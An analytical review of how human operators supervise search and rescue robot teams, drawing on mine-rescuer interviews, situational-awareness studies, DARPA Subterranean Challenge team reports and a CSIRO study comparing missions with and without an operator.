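The Kentucky researchers interviewed ten people for about an hour each, including trainers, engineers, a safety officer and a company superintendent with 50 years' experience. Seven had worked in a real mine emergency, which only an estimated 15 per cent of certified American mine rescuers have done. Earlier interviewees recommended most of the participants, which is a practical way to reach a small profession but may favour people who know one another and think alike.

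Nearly all of them put gas first, especially methane, carbon monoxide and oxygen. As one said, "if you don't have air quality numbers, the rest of it is irrelevant." Experienced rescuers can also use gas readings to detect what they cannot see, such as a fire when carbon monoxide is high. One ranked water next, because crews cut the power underground and water then builds up in the travel ways and air passages.

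The mine rescue crews wanted maps that used the symbols they had trained on and showed roof falls, refuge chambers, whether ventilation doors were open, and whether the stoppings (walls that direct the airflow) were intact. They also wanted to correct the map themselves. Police search professionals have similar needs, according to *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search* (2026), which recommends a map-centred screen and a record of each change to the search plan, the evidence for it and who approved it. Such a record would also help in a mine, where a commander may need to know whether a roof fall was marked on the map from a laser scan or from somebody's memory.

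The interviewees disagreed about how often the robot should report. One wanted an update every 10 to 15 minutes, to leave time to think and circulate a plan. Others wanted one every five minutes, every 1,000 feet or every ten feet, and one wanted data as fast as the robot could send it. For a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second, every 1,000 feet means about every ten minutes, which is close to the first request, while every ten feet means every six seconds. The requests also mix how often the robot sends data with how often people want to look at it. An interface could collect every reading, summarise the readings every 15 minutes and sound an alarm immediately if the robot detects explosive gas or a survivor.

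Another interviewee wanted gas readings only when they reached certain levels, to avoid "useless data". This would save attention and bandwidth, but silence could then mean either that the air is clean or that the robot can no longer report. The robot would need to send a brief regular signal to show that it can still report.

The interviewees also disagreed about screens and trust. Some wanted everything in one place, while others wanted each screen to show one kind of data or one section of the mine. One person did not trust anything electronic and considered a 1 per cent failure rate unacceptable, but another was willing to rely on a robot after a successful mission. Several wanted people to keep control, and one said "data—yes, decision-making—no". Yet one interviewee also wanted the robot to return on its own if it found fire, explosives or a person. That makes sense when the radio is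 dead and the robot has to bring its findings out itself, but it means letting the robot decide what it has found and act on that decision.

The researchers turned these requests into 40 design recommendations, including adjustable update intervals and a display of the time since the last update. They did not build or test an interface, and they say the recommendations need trials.

### A robot last heard from four minutes ago

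The time since the last update matters because a robot's icon looks just as precise on the map after its position has become uncertain. Suppose a robot can move at 0.5 metres per second and was last heard from 240 seconds ago. The farthest it can have travelled is

maximum distance = top speed × age of the position = 0.5 × 240 = 120 metres

One interviewee described a mine with "breaks", or cross-passages, every 80 feet. In that mine, the robot could be up to 120 metres from its icon, or almost five breaks, and this maximum distance grows by another 30 metres every minute. If the plotted position was already wrong by up to five metres, the maximum is 125 metres.

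The robot may also be where the icon shows it, stuck on a rock. The display should make clear that 120 metres is the farthest the robot could have driven, not a prediction of how far it went. On open ground, this limit would be a circle around the last known position, but in a mine the display should shade every passage the robot could have reached by driving up to 120 metres, including side tunnels.

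Operators may misread the shading because phone maps have taught them something else. As Ranasinghe, Krukar and Kray (2018), in *Visualizing Location Uncertainty on Mobile Devices*, explain, the blue circle on an Android phone by default marks an area with a 68 per cent chance of containing the user. The user therefore has nearly a one-in-three chance of being outside it, whereas a robot should never be outside its farthest-possible limit. A few words beside the map would prevent this confusion. At 14:10, the operator might see:

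- Last position: 14:06, four minutes ago.
- Possible position now: anywhere in the shaded passages, up to 120 metres away.
- Last known action: driving forward. No confirmation that it has stopped.
- Carbon monoxide: 40 parts per million at the last position at 14:06. No reading since.
- Next report: due at 14:08, now two minutes late.

The gas reading needs its own timestamp because gas can spread while the robot stands still. If the interface colours safe readings green, an old reading should fade to grey, since it no longer shows that the air is safe. The interface should also measure a reading's age from when the robot took it, not from when the message arrived. Otherwise, when a robot comes back into radio range and delivers several minutes of stored readings at once, they would all look new. This matters most for robots designed to keep exploring without a radio link.

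### Labels in place of raw images

A short label such as "victim" or "gas leak" needs far less bandwidth than video and is quicker to understand. Researchers call such labelled facts semantic information. *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness* (Ruan, Betta and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 22 responders in eight countries, including firefighters, medical staff and commanders.

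On a scale from 1 to 5, the responders rated the usefulness of semantic information at an average of 3.6 for building situation awareness and 3.9 for helping to predict or reduce unforeseen emergencies. They wanted labels for victims, hazardous materials, obstacles and clear paths. One stressed the distance to dangerous objects such as a gas tank. Junior responders tended to want information about objects, locations and risks, while senior ones were more interested in risks and the wider context, such as the nearest medical centre.

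A score of 3.6 is only mildly positive, even though the researchers recruited respondents through their professional contacts and most already liked robots. The researchers say a favourable view of semantic information is natural in such a group. Respondents also had practical worries, such as slow or unstable links, fragmented data and false information. Sixteen named exploring the site in person as a way to find out what was happening, and the same number named cameras.

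Twenty respondents specified how accurate the labels would need to be. On average, they required 67.8 per cent accuracy to find the labels useful and 74.6 per cent to trust them. Of the other two, one would accept any accuracy if responders knew how reliable the labels were, and the other said the requirement depends on the situation.

Both objections are sensible, because a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish missed victims from false alarms. Suppose a robot takes 1,000 pictures and 20 of them show a victim. A detector that correctly classifies 75 per cent of the pictures with victims and 75 per cent of those without will find 15 victims, miss five and raise 245 false alarms. Only 15 of its 260 alerts, or about 6 per cent, will be correct. A detector that never reported a victim would be 98 per cent accurate but would miss all 20. Asking responders how many missed victims and how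 many false alarms they could tolerate would be more informative.

### One score for a whole scene

Even accurate labels can become too numerous to follow. *A framework for semantics-based situational awareness during mobile robot deployments* (2025), also from the Birmingham group, proposes a single score called Situational Semantic Richness. It runs from 0 to 1 and indicates how much is going on around the robot that may need the operator's attention. The version that the researchers tested combines four indicators, each with its own score from 0 to 1:

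- Laser noise, which can disrupt the robot's navigation.
- Risk to the robot from hazard signs, which depends on the type of hazard and falls with the square of the distance, so a sign twice as far away counts a quarter as much.
- Signs of human activity, meaning belongings such as phones, keys and bags. Things that people usually carry on their bodies count more, and the score also takes account of how spread out the objects are.
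- Radiation, from the dose rate at the robot.

If S is an indicator's score and W its weight, the program first calculates

R = W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + W₃S₃ + W₄S₄

The weight of each indicator rises exponentially with its score, so that mild readings do not hide a severe one. The program then converts R to the 0-to-1 scale and takes a weighted average of the latest five results, which arrive one second apart. The newest result counts for about 57 per cent and the one before it for about 35 per cent. Averaging reduces the effect of a false detection lasting one second, but it can still change the score noticeably.

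The researchers tested the score on a Jackal, a small wheeled robot, in a mock disaster scene. They laid out hazard signs, personal belongings and a piece of uranium rock, and added artificial laser noise. The rock was so weakly radioactive that the robot could not detect it from more than ten centimetres away. When the researchers tested one type of signal at a time, the score closely followed the strongest indicator. They then ran 12 combinations of two or three signals five times each. In most combinations with strong signals, the indicators correlated at least moderately with the overall score.

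The calculation therefore behaves as its designers intended. The test does not show that an operator should look at a scene that scores 0.8, because the researchers chose the categories and curves largely by judgement and did not measure operators' performance in the test.

In one run, the robot turned towards a black curtain and its camera lost sight of the last hazard sign. The risk indicator dropped, although the hazard was still there. A low score can therefore mean either that there are few hazards or that the robot is not detecting them. An operator would need to know which sensors were working and how recently they had covered the area.

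The score would also need considerable changes before a mine-rescue team could use it. The tested version omits gas readings, which the interviewees wanted most. It also treats signs for poison and inhalation hazards as low risk because these hazards pose little danger to a robot, although they could kill the crew following it. The researchers intend experts to adjust such settings for each mission.

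### Testing the indicators on operators

Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues tested some of these indicators on people, though not the combined score, in *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025). They recruited 16 university staff and students for a simulated search. In each five-minute run, participants had to find victims, bring the robot to an endpoint and solve shape-matching puzzles. They could switch at any time between steering the robot themselves and letting it navigate autonomously. Everyone did one run with indicators for human activity, radiation and laser noise, and another without them. When an indicator rose, a warning sounded.

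The researchers analysed results from 14 people. With the indicators, participants switched the level of autonomy significantly faster when the situation changed, reported a lower workload and had more trust in their own awareness. They did not find significantly more victims, reach the endpoint significantly more often or do significantly better at the puzzles. But each run had only two victims, and with so few participants the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

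The positive results are also fairly weak. The researchers compared 12 measures without correcting for the greater chance of a false positive, which they justify by calling the study exploratory. A strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.004, and the lowest, for workload, was 0.007. The sound may explain much of the benefit, since participants heard it only in the run with indicators. It could also slow them down, as some waited for the three-second warning to finish before switching.

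The increase in trust is hard to interpret because the experiment did not use freeze-probe questions to check whether participants' awareness was accurate. The researchers also excluded a woman who never used autonomous navigation and said she had "zero trust in any robot system". Her results could not have shown much about switching, but the mine interviews suggest that rescue teams include people like her.

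### Five gaps in awareness

A faster response helps when an operator notices a problem too late, but operators can lack awareness in other ways. In *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who had repeatedly worked with robots in settings such as disaster exercises, farms, mines and factories. Most of the researchers work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

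Under the framework, operators do not need to know everything all the time. An operator needs little detail about a robot crossing an easy stretch of tunnel but much more when it reaches loose rubble. If the robot loses contact there, she knows less about it just when she needs to know more. The framework identifies five gaps between the awareness a person has and the awareness the task requires. The example of excessive awareness below is invented, because the interviewees gave no specific one.

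| Gap | Example | Interface remedy | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | An operator looking elsewhere is slow to notice a low-battery warning. | Sound an alert. | In use. Tested together with on-screen indicators, which led to faster switching. |
| Lost | An operator watches one robot for too long and never notices another heading into a ditch. | Track the operator's gaze and remind her to check the other robots. | Suggested, not tested in these studies. |
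| Inaccurate | Operators misjudge the terrain and force a slow robot up a rocky slope, where it rolls over. | Let the operator ask the robot what surface it is on. | Suggested, not tested in these studies. |
| Incomplete | A drone flies backwards and its pilot cannot tell why until after the flight. | Provide an explanation on request. | Suggested, not tested in these studies. |
| Excessive | An operator reads every gas value from six robots in clean air. | Let her hide details that the task does not require. | Map filters in use, effect not measured. |

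A stale position makes the operator's awareness inaccurate if she believes the robot is still at its icon when it has moved. Her awareness is only incomplete if the display shows that the same position is four minutes old, because she then knows not to send a team straight to the icon, even though she doesn't know where the robot is.

Some remedies can create new problems. Interviewees warned that people struggle to tell too many sounds apart and start to ignore them. They suggested replacing beeps with short spoken messages such as "low battery going home". Explanations also take time, which an operator may not have if the robot is sliding towards a hole.

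Eleven of the 16 interviewees described acting late and nine described missing something, so these problems are not rare. But 14 of the 16 were robotics researchers or engineers, and their suggestion of asking a robot to explain its reasoning may appeal less to a mine rescuer wearing a breathing mask with a limited air supply.

### Preferences and performance

Interviews with experienced rescuers are the best evidence here about what a robot should report. People who have worked in mines know the importance of ventilation doors and of rising water after a power cut, which an experiment with university volunteers would probably not have revealed. A designer would be foolish to wait for a controlled trial before putting oxygen levels on the screen.

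Preferences are a much weaker guide to how an interface should present this information. The mine rescuers contradicted one another about screens and update intervals, and they were mostly imagining an interface they had never used. In the operator experiment, people felt better about the task, but their search results were not measurably better. Letting each crew customise its screen would settle the disagreement over layout, but crews may choose a comfortable layout that omits something important.

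A useful trial would give mine rescuers the same simulated emergency with and without the age of the data shown on the map. Partway through, the experimenters would cut the radio link and use freeze-probe questions to ask where the robot could be, which gas readings were still current and whether to send in a team. They could also check whether the crews that felt most certain were the most accurate.

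## One supervisor and a robot team underground

Between 2019 and 2021, the Subterranean Challenge gave engineers a reason to build such interfaces and use them underground. In this competition, run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), one person and a team of robots searched places with intermittent radio contact. Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues (2022), in *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*, put the competition's cost at $82 million.

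In August 2019, teams searched a research mine in Pittsburgh (the Tunnel Circuit), and in February 2020 they searched a nuclear power plant that had never opened (the Urban Circuit). The pandemic ended plans for a cave round. Eight teams reached the final, held in a huge cavern in Louisville, Kentucky, in September 2021. The course combined tunnels, urban passages and caves, with smoke, stairs and openings that closed behind the robots.

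### The rules

Only the operator, whom DARPA called the "Human Supervisor", could communicate with the robots once they had entered the course. A pit crew of up to nine people in the early rounds, and four in the final, could carry and start the robots but had no access to their data. Each team had 30 minutes to set up and then 60 minutes to search, except in the two preliminary runs before the final one, when it had 30 minutes to search.

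The robots had to find objects such as phones, backpacks, rooms filled with gas and mannequins representing survivors. A report earned a point if it named the right type of object and placed it within five metres of its true position. The operator learned immediately from the scoring server whether each report was correct.

Teams could submit only 40 reports for 20 objects in the early rounds and 45 reports for 40 objects in the final. The limit in the final gave them a strong incentive to check each report, according to Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*. A team that found every object in the final could make only five mistakes, but no team came close to that. The winner, CERBERUS, used all 45 reports and scored 23 points, so 22 of its reports failed.

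Under these rules, the operator had to split one hour between directing the robots and checking what they had found. Preparing a robot for longer than 30 minutes also took time away from the search.

### From a detection to a point

Suppose a robot walks past a backpack. A neural network finds the backpack in the camera image and labels it. The laser scanner measures its distance, which the robot combines with its estimate of its own position to place the backpack on the map. When the robot has a connection, it sends the label, the location and the image to the operator's computer. She checks that the image matches the label and that the location makes sense, corrects either if necessary, and submits the report. If the report fails, she can move the marker and use up another report.

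Most of these steps can go wrong. The University of Colorado's team, MARBLE, came third with 18 points from 34 reports. Figures in *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) show that 11 of the 16 failed reports named a real object but put it more than five metres from where it was. All 11 were phones, gas or electronic cubes, which the robot detected by measuring radio signals or carbon dioxide. Once a reading passed a threshold, the robot reported its own position as the object's.

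False alarms were common because the detectors had to work in places that were not in their training data. A detector gives each possible object a confidence score, and engineers choose the score at which it sends an alert. With a high threshold, the robot misses a dusty helmet half hidden behind a rock, while with a low one it also reports rocks that look like helmets. The teams had good reason to set the threshold low, since the operator could reject false alarms but could not submit an object she didn't know about.

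A camera also sees the same object many times as the robot approaches. *Early Recall, Late Precision* (2022) describes the detection system of CoSTAR, a team led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. According to the paper, the detector produced more than 9,000 detections in the preliminary round, and the robots combined them into fewer than 300 reports. The radio network could carry that many, but they could still have been far too many for a person, because 300 reports at 15 seconds each would take 75 minutes, longer than any run. The operator's computer therefore grouped the reports again.

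Team CSIRO Data61, formed by CSIRO and two partners, also filtered detections on board the robots. Its software tracked where each detection was in space, so that repeated sightings of one backpack became a single candidate. An earlier version compared a new detection only with the same robot's recent ones. Kottege, Williams and colleagues (2023) explain in *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy* that the team rebuilt the tracker for the final to compare each new detection with every robot's full detection history. A robot returning along a corridor, or a second robot following the first, could then add to an existing record instead of creating a new one. Robinson and colleagues report that on-board tracking greatly reduced the number of candidates while letting the team keep its threshold low.

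The drones in *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022), from the Czech-Canadian team CTU-CRAS-NORLAB, used a stricter filter and reported only objects they had detected several times with enough confidence. This saves bandwidth and the supervisor's attention, but a drone that glimpsed a casualty only once, through a gap, would not report it.

Both kinds of error remained in MARBLE's results after filtering. Its operator had to review 21 of the robots' camera reports to score six objects, because ten reports were false and five were repeats. The detectors also missed five other objects that the robots' cameras had captured. The operator found those in the video, which the team had added during the final event after noticing spare bandwidth.

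One badly chosen setting could undo much of this filtering. DARPA had specified a carbon dioxide concentration of 3,000 parts per million for the gas rooms, but CERBERUS set its alert at 1,500 to pick up leaks from further away. Its software grouped nearby readings, then sent the group again whenever a stronger reading changed the group's estimated position. As one robot walked towards a leak, it sent 30 gas reports in five minutes. The reports queued in order of arrival, and the operator had to work through them while directing the other robots. He scored nothing between minutes 15 and 33. A rescue service would want reports of possible survivors to go to the front of such a queue.

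### Directing robots without driving them

CERBERUS, an international team of universities and companies, began with a computer for almost every robot. In the Tunnel Circuit, its operator could have four computers for controlling robots and a fifth for checking objects, according to *CERBERUS* (Tranzatto, Mascarich and colleagues, 2022). The team finished sixth out of eleven with five points. Four of them came from a rover that the operator drove by joystick after both walking robots had stopped making progress. The rover trailed a fibre-optic cable, which made teleoperation practical.

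For the Urban Circuit, the team cut the robot controls to two computers and kept a separate screen for objects. The robots also stopped streaming detailed laser scans and terrain maps, and sent them only when the operator asked. Reviewing both rounds, the team concluded that the operator's errors made up a significant share of all mistakes. The team attributed these errors to the pressure of competing, the number of computers and too little practice in unfamiliar places.

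In the final, the operator controlled everything from one computer with two screens. One screen showed the shared map, each robot's last received position and the reports. The operator used the other to select a robot and tell it to explore an area, go to the edge of the known map or come back. Only the selected robot could send video.

Switching between robots still took time because the operator often had to request the new robot's map or sensor data and wait, sometimes for several seconds, before he could choose a goal. In the fan-out formula, this is interaction time that produces no instruction. Tranzatto and colleagues say that switching, together with checking reports, overloaded him, and that a single interface would have helped. He placed only three of the eight radio relays his robots carried, partly because he had no attention left to decide where they should go.

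MARBLE gave its robots more independence. Each one chose where to explore without instructions, and the operator could send it to a point on the map or take over with a joystick. The team used only four robots so that the operator could deal properly with a problem on any one of them. In the final hour, apart from launching the robots, the operator took the joystick five times:

| What the operator tried to do | Time spent | Result |
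|---|---|---|
| Get a robot through a narrow cave corridor | 4 min | Led to two points |
| Guide a robot through fog | 9 min 58 s | Led to six points |
| Keep a robot away from the course exit | 24 s | Robot stayed on the course |
| Take a robot down some stairs | 3 min 20 s | Failed because the connection was intermittent |
| Keep another robot away from the exit | 21 s | Robot stayed on the course |

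The fog is the strongest argument for keeping a person involved. The robot's software couldn't plan a path through it, but the operator could see enough in the compressed video to continue. Once through, the robot went back to exploring on its own. The two interventions near the exit did little harm, but they look more like under-reliance, since the planner already treated that area as explored and was unlikely to send a robot there.

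The operator intervened only five times, but the interventions took 18 minutes in total, or 30 per cent of the run. The operator could spend that long on them only because the other robots carried on by themselves. According to Biggie and colleagues, the operator still missed three further objects because of the workload, despite having received information about them.

CSIRO used what it called directed autonomy, in which the operator sets priorities and the robots divide up the work. They assign tasks, such as exploring a side passage, through a kind of auction in which each robot bids according to how well placed and equipped it is, and the best bidder takes the task. The operator can still assign a task directly. She can also mark a region on the map and raise the priority of everything inside it, or of every path that passes through it. Prioritizing paths is useful at the mouth of a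 tunnel, because she doesn't need to know how far the tunnel goes.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how an operator can redirect the search without choosing which robot should go. Suppose exploring any new area is worth 100 points, less one point for each metre of travel. For a robot 20 metres from a side room and 60 metres from a tunnel, the room is worth 80 and the tunnel 40, so it would go to the room. The operator suspects that survivors went down the tunnel and doubles the 100 points for paths through its entrance. The tunnel is now worth 200 − 60 = 140 to this robot, but another robot only 30 metres from the entrance would bid 170 and win, leaving the first free to search the room.

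This works only if the weights are right. If her priority had added only 30 points, the tunnel would have been worth 70 to the first robot, and that robot, if working alone, would still have chosen the room. Sriganesh, Maier and colleagues note in *Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches* (2024) that CSIRO's engineers found these rewards hard to tune and had to adjust them for different environments. Robinson and colleagues report that the CSIRO team still found directed autonomy the most effective way of operating in the challenge.

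### Copilot

CoSTAR tried to reduce a different part of the workload, remembering what had to happen next. Preparing one robot takes a long series of steps, and the steps for several robots overlap. In the Urban Circuit, a pit crew member worked through paper checklists and told the operator what to do. DARPA then cut the staging team from ten people to five, including the operator, and lifting each robot took two people, so CoSTAR wanted software to take over the checklists.

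According to *NeBula* (2021), the resulting program, Copilot, treats the operator as a member of the robot team and schedules tasks for both her and the robots, taking into account limits such as her workload.

*Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes problems with the first version. It kept track of the tasks so the operator no longer had to remember them, but for most tasks she still had to press start in the new program, do part of the work by hand and then confirm whether it had succeeded. The display made this worse as the team grew. It listed tasks in one long column with the four most urgent at the top, which became awkward to use when several robots each had a dozen or more tasks and some had to wait.

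The developers had tested that version mostly in simulation with up to three robots, or with one real robot. Real hardware had loose cables and sensors that failed to start, and tasks varied in how long they took. For the final, the team automated most of the tasks.

The improved Copilot first builds a task list for the robots the operator selects. Each task has an expected duration, an earliest start, a latest finish and a list of tasks that must come before it. The list for four robots has about 60 tasks. A planning program then finds an order that satisfies all these conditions. It makes a new plan about every 1.5 seconds, and whenever a task runs late or the operator changes strategy.

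Copilot checks that the conditions for starting a task hold, runs the task and checks the result. If the task fails, Copilot retries it several times and gives it more time to finish. If it still fails, Copilot passes the failure to the operator, who can investigate or order another retry. The operator can also reset completed tasks, for example when a robot has to reboot during the mission.

In a hypothetical example, a robot is 20 minutes into a 30-minute setup and still has 12 minutes of tasks left, each depending on the one before. No valid plan can meet the deadline, so Copilot extends it by two minutes, letting setup run into the search. In critical cases it notifies the operator, who might decide to send in a different robot first. With a paper checklist, she would have to notice the conflict herself.

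A crew member still has to press the robot's power button, and the operator starts the base software and chooses the robots. Before a robot enters the course, she must give a go or no-go decision, after which deployment is automatic. This is a sensible point to ask for approval, since a robot that has walked into a cave may be out of reach a few minutes later. The general rule in *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) is that Copilot takes over planning and scheduling but carries out tasks itself only where safety isn't critical.

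The team also replaced its screens with a new interface influenced by strategy games such as *StarCraft*. It showed each robot's condition beside its Copilot tasks, with a 3D map on the right. More than 30 sensors and status indicators were available for each robot, but the interface hid most of them unless they were needed. A robot's status flashed red if the robot had fallen over, had a low battery or needed help.

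| Measure | Urban Circuit, 2020 | Final event, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to send in a robot | More than 5.5 minutes on average | Six robots in 5 minutes 31 seconds in the first run; under a minute each for the first three in the other two runs |
| Time to review a reported object | About 90 seconds | Target of 15 seconds |
| Use of a separate 3D viewer | More than half of the operator's time | Little, apart from some debugging in the last run |

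The deployment times are impressive. At the earlier rate, sending in six robots would have taken 33 minutes, more than half of a one-hour run. However, Copilot, the interface, the size of the crew and the course all changed between the two events, and the team had another year and a half to practise. The comparison therefore supports the system as a whole but can't show how much of the improvement came from Copilot.

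It also can't show that the operator's workload fell, because Kaufmann and colleagues analysed mouse movements, screen recordings and log files but left a structured assessment of workload for later. Each review took about a sixth of the time it had before, so the team lowered its detection threshold and had the operator check nearly six times as many reports. That was probably a good use of the time saved, but it left her as busy with reports as before.

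### When a robot loses contact

All four teams expected robots to go out of range, and the robots were allowed to keep working when that happened. The teams differed in what would make a robot return.

| Team | What the robot did out of contact | What the operator saw when contact returned |
|---|---|---|
| CERBERUS | Returned to the last point with a connection, or explored for a set time and then came back | An updated map and position, with new reports in a queue and a sound for each |
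| MARBLE | Explored until it had three unreported objects, or for five minutes with at least one | An updated map and the robot's planned path, with new reports flashing and repeats in grey |
| CSIRO | Explored, and returned to exchange data as one of its tasks | Stored maps and reports, with a display of what had still to download |
| CoSTAR | Explored on its own and stored what it found | Stored maps and reports in the 3D view, with Copilot again able to pass on commands |

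CERBERUS's operator gave each robot between five and 13 minutes to explore, and the walk back could take just as long. During that time, the map showed the robot's last received position. The robots walked at up to 0.7 metres per second, so after ten minutes a robot could have been 420 metres from its marker. It was usually much closer, since the robot that travelled farthest covered only 687 metres in the whole hour.

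Two of the team's robots got stuck in the same way. Each was walking through an area it had already mapped when a new obstacle blocked its path, and it tried to retrace its steps into the obstacle. Only the operator could cancel this manoeuvre. He did so for one robot, which was in radio range, and sent it to explore elsewhere. The other was out of range. He did not know it was still working, and it stayed there for the rest of the run.

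The stranded robot could explore a cave on its own, but it relied on a human to call off a failed recovery manoeuvre, and the human was absent. A time limit on the manoeuvre might have been enough to solve this. After failing to move for two minutes, the robot could have planned another route without asking.

MARBLE's rule for returning balanced exploration against the risk of losing information, so a robot that had found one survivor would not spend half an hour looking for more before reporting it. The robot also had to stay in contact until its pictures had uploaded, because the team counted a report without its picture as unreported. This delayed the robot's return to exploring but gave the operator a picture to judge. Each robot also rebroadcast its neighbours' messages, so a robot with no direct connection could still send a report through another.

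CSIRO took this further with software called Mule, which treated urgent and lasting data differently. It sent video and status messages only once, and they were lost if nobody received them, since an old video frame has little value. It stored maps and object reports and passed them from robot to robot until they reached the base. The operator could see what data each robot still had to deliver, which would help her decide whether to wait for that robot or send it away again.

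In the final run, one of CSIRO's walking robots fell over underground. Another robot passed nearby, collected its data and carried the data back into range. The data showed an object that the operator reported with less than 30 seconds left, bringing the team level with CERBERUS on 23 points. CERBERUS won on a tie-break because it had scored its last point earlier.

The operator's workload is uneven because each returning robot can deliver many minutes of findings at once. CoSTAR had tested its system with up to 11 vehicles but preferred six in large environments, partly because more robots would have overloaded the network when they returned with their data. The fan-out formula would not have predicted this limit because it is based on the operator's time and does not include bandwidth.

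### How far the results carry

The teams' scores are a poor basis for ranking the four interfaces. CoSTAR had the most elaborate assistant and came fifth, with 13 points, but its robots, sensors, maps and radios also differed from those of the other teams, as did its luck with falls and breakdowns. Only one run counted towards the final result. CSIRO had won the preliminary round, which ended the day before, with CERBERUS third. Kottege and colleagues wrote that their team, CSIRO, was "1 minute, 1 cm, or 1 extra artefact report" from first place in the final.

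The operators were also unusually well prepared. CERBERUS lists 86 days of field tests during the competition, and in the last year it had two people training for the operator's job. They practised with the engineers who had built the system, so they could ask why a robot behaved oddly and have someone fix it before the next trip. A fire officer who uses a robot team twice a year would know much less about how the robots behave.

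Operators in the competition had some help that would not be available in a rescue. They knew in advance what types of object to look for, and the server showed them immediately whether a report was right. This let them retry with a corrected position and learn during the run which detections to trust. In a collapsed mine, checking a report may mean sending in a crew. The limit of 45 reports discouraged careless guesses, but wasting a report is far less serious than putting a rescuer in danger.

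The single-operator arrangement was also partly artificial. Team Explorer, which came fourth, had colleagues remind its operator of tasks so that the operator could concentrate on the robots. A rescue service could go further and have one person direct the robots while another checked the reports, but the competition could not test this because its rules prohibited it. The competition also did not compare the robots with and without an operator. Robinson and colleagues later made that comparison in 16 controlled missions.

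The challenge showed that one operator can supervise several mostly independent robots for an hour underground, but that the operator's attention can become the limit before the robots do. In its analysis of the final, which Sriganesh and colleagues quote, DARPA concluded that "the human teammate is often the critical performance limiter". Three teams' accounts give specific evidence for this: CERBERUS left relays unused, MARBLE missed objects and CoSTAR had to speed up its reviews.

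### What later designs kept

Sriganesh and colleagues, a Carnegie Mellon group that had taken part in Team Explorer, built a new system from these lessons. They kept the adjustable levels of autonomy, from direct steering to independent exploration. An operator can also drive one robot and have others follow in a convoy, so she has fewer robots to direct separately.

The main changes are meant to prevent mistakes and conflicting commands. The touchscreen shows only actions that are currently possible, so the button for starting a convoy appears only when the operator has selected several robots. Each robot also checks whether it can carry out a request. For instance, if its mapping software has not started, it will not enter a mode that needs a map.

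The new system allows several operators, each with a separate control station. Each robot obeys only one station at a time, so that it doesn't act on contradictory orders from different operators. An operator can lock a robot to her station, and nobody else can take it over until she releases the lock. This would suit a large incident in which a crew at the entrance and a distant operations centre both want the same robot. The system needs a way to break the lock if the station holding it loses power or contact. Otherwise, the robot could be stranded even though another operator is available to control it.

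## Sixteen search missions with and without a human operator

To measure what an operator adds, researchers from CSIRO and Monash University had the CSIRO team's robots search the same courses once with an operator who could intervene and once without. Robinson and colleagues report 16 missions lasting ten hours in total. Twelve belong to this comparison, and the other four are earlier cave runs that prompted it.

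### The cave runs

The CSIRO team staged its own cave round in natural caves at Chillagoe, Queensland, to replace the one DARPA had cancelled. It made four one-hour runs, all with an operator, and found 16 of 44 objects, four in each run. The robots travelled 2,425 metres. Operators drove them by joystick for less than nine minutes of the four hours, to send them to other parts of the caves. Redirecting the robots led to two additional detections, and operators identified two objects themselves by inspecting the map.

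The researchers took the short driving time as a sign that the robots might manage alone. The cave runs are weak evidence for this because there was no run without an operator for comparison. An operator may need only a few seconds to send a robot down the right passage, and a team that finds 36 per cent of the objects could still improve a lot with better directions.

### Six pairs of missions

The 12 controlled missions took place over three days at CSIRO's test site in Brisbane. Each lasted 30 minutes and had 16 objects to find, including ropes, helmets and a mannequin representing a survivor. The researchers changed the course each day with fencing and barrels, which created narrow passages and dead ends. The operator could intervene at any time in the odd-numbered missions, while in the even-numbered ones the robots searched the same course without his directions. Most missions used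 two tracked robots and a four-legged Spot, but missions 3 and 4 had a second Spot.

Two operators each ran three pairs of missions, starting each pair with the mission in which they could intervene. Both were experts with about 100 previous runs, half of them as lead operator.

In the even-numbered missions, the operator still checked each detection before submitting it, because the detectors raised too many false alarms. He could correct an object's label or position only in the odd-numbered missions. Safety staff followed the robots in both conditions and could stop them in an emergency. The researchers had also placed the radio relays in advance, because the robots could not decide where to put them. The comparison therefore leaves out relay placement, which was one of the operator's jobs in the competition, and an operator might help more in a place without a network.

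Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010) recommended a division of labour similar to this one in an earlier paper, *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search*. They concluded that navigation was the limiting factor when people searched with several robots, so they favoured automating it and leaving people to identify the targets.

### What the operators added

| Missions | Found with operator's directions | Found without | What happened |
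|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 15 | 15 | With directions, the robots detected the fifteenth object after 18.5 minutes, against 27 without |
| 3 and 4 | 16 | 13 | The robots had a fourth team member in both missions |
| 5 and 6 | 14 | 7 | Without directions, the robots got stuck at a narrow passage |
| 7 and 8 | 14 | 14 | Without directions, the team scored two more objects just after time ran out |
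| 9 and 10 | 15 | 14 | Both teams covered about the same ground |
| 11 and 12 | 16 | 16 | Without directions, the robots finished about four minutes sooner |

The mission counts add up to 90 of 96 objects found with an operator's directions and 79 of 96 without. Robinson and colleagues report 81 instead of 79, apparently because they include the two late finds in mission 8.

Seven of the 11 extra objects came from missions 5 and 6. In four of the six pairs, the scores were equal or differed by one. The human-led team found more objects in three pairs and the other three were tied. If the operator made no difference and each untied pair could go either way, all three would still favour the same condition one time in four:

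2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25

Missions 6 and 8 show how much chance matters. Both used the second course, and the operator could not direct the robots in either, but one team found seven objects in time and the other found 14. That difference is as large as the largest difference between a human-led mission and its pair.

The totals for the other measures also favoured the human-led teams, except for the time operators took to respond.

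| Measure | With operator's directions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled by all robots | 9,455 m | 8,324 m |
| Unique ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average time from detection to operator's review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from review to scoring | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |
| Safety-related events | 2 | 3 |

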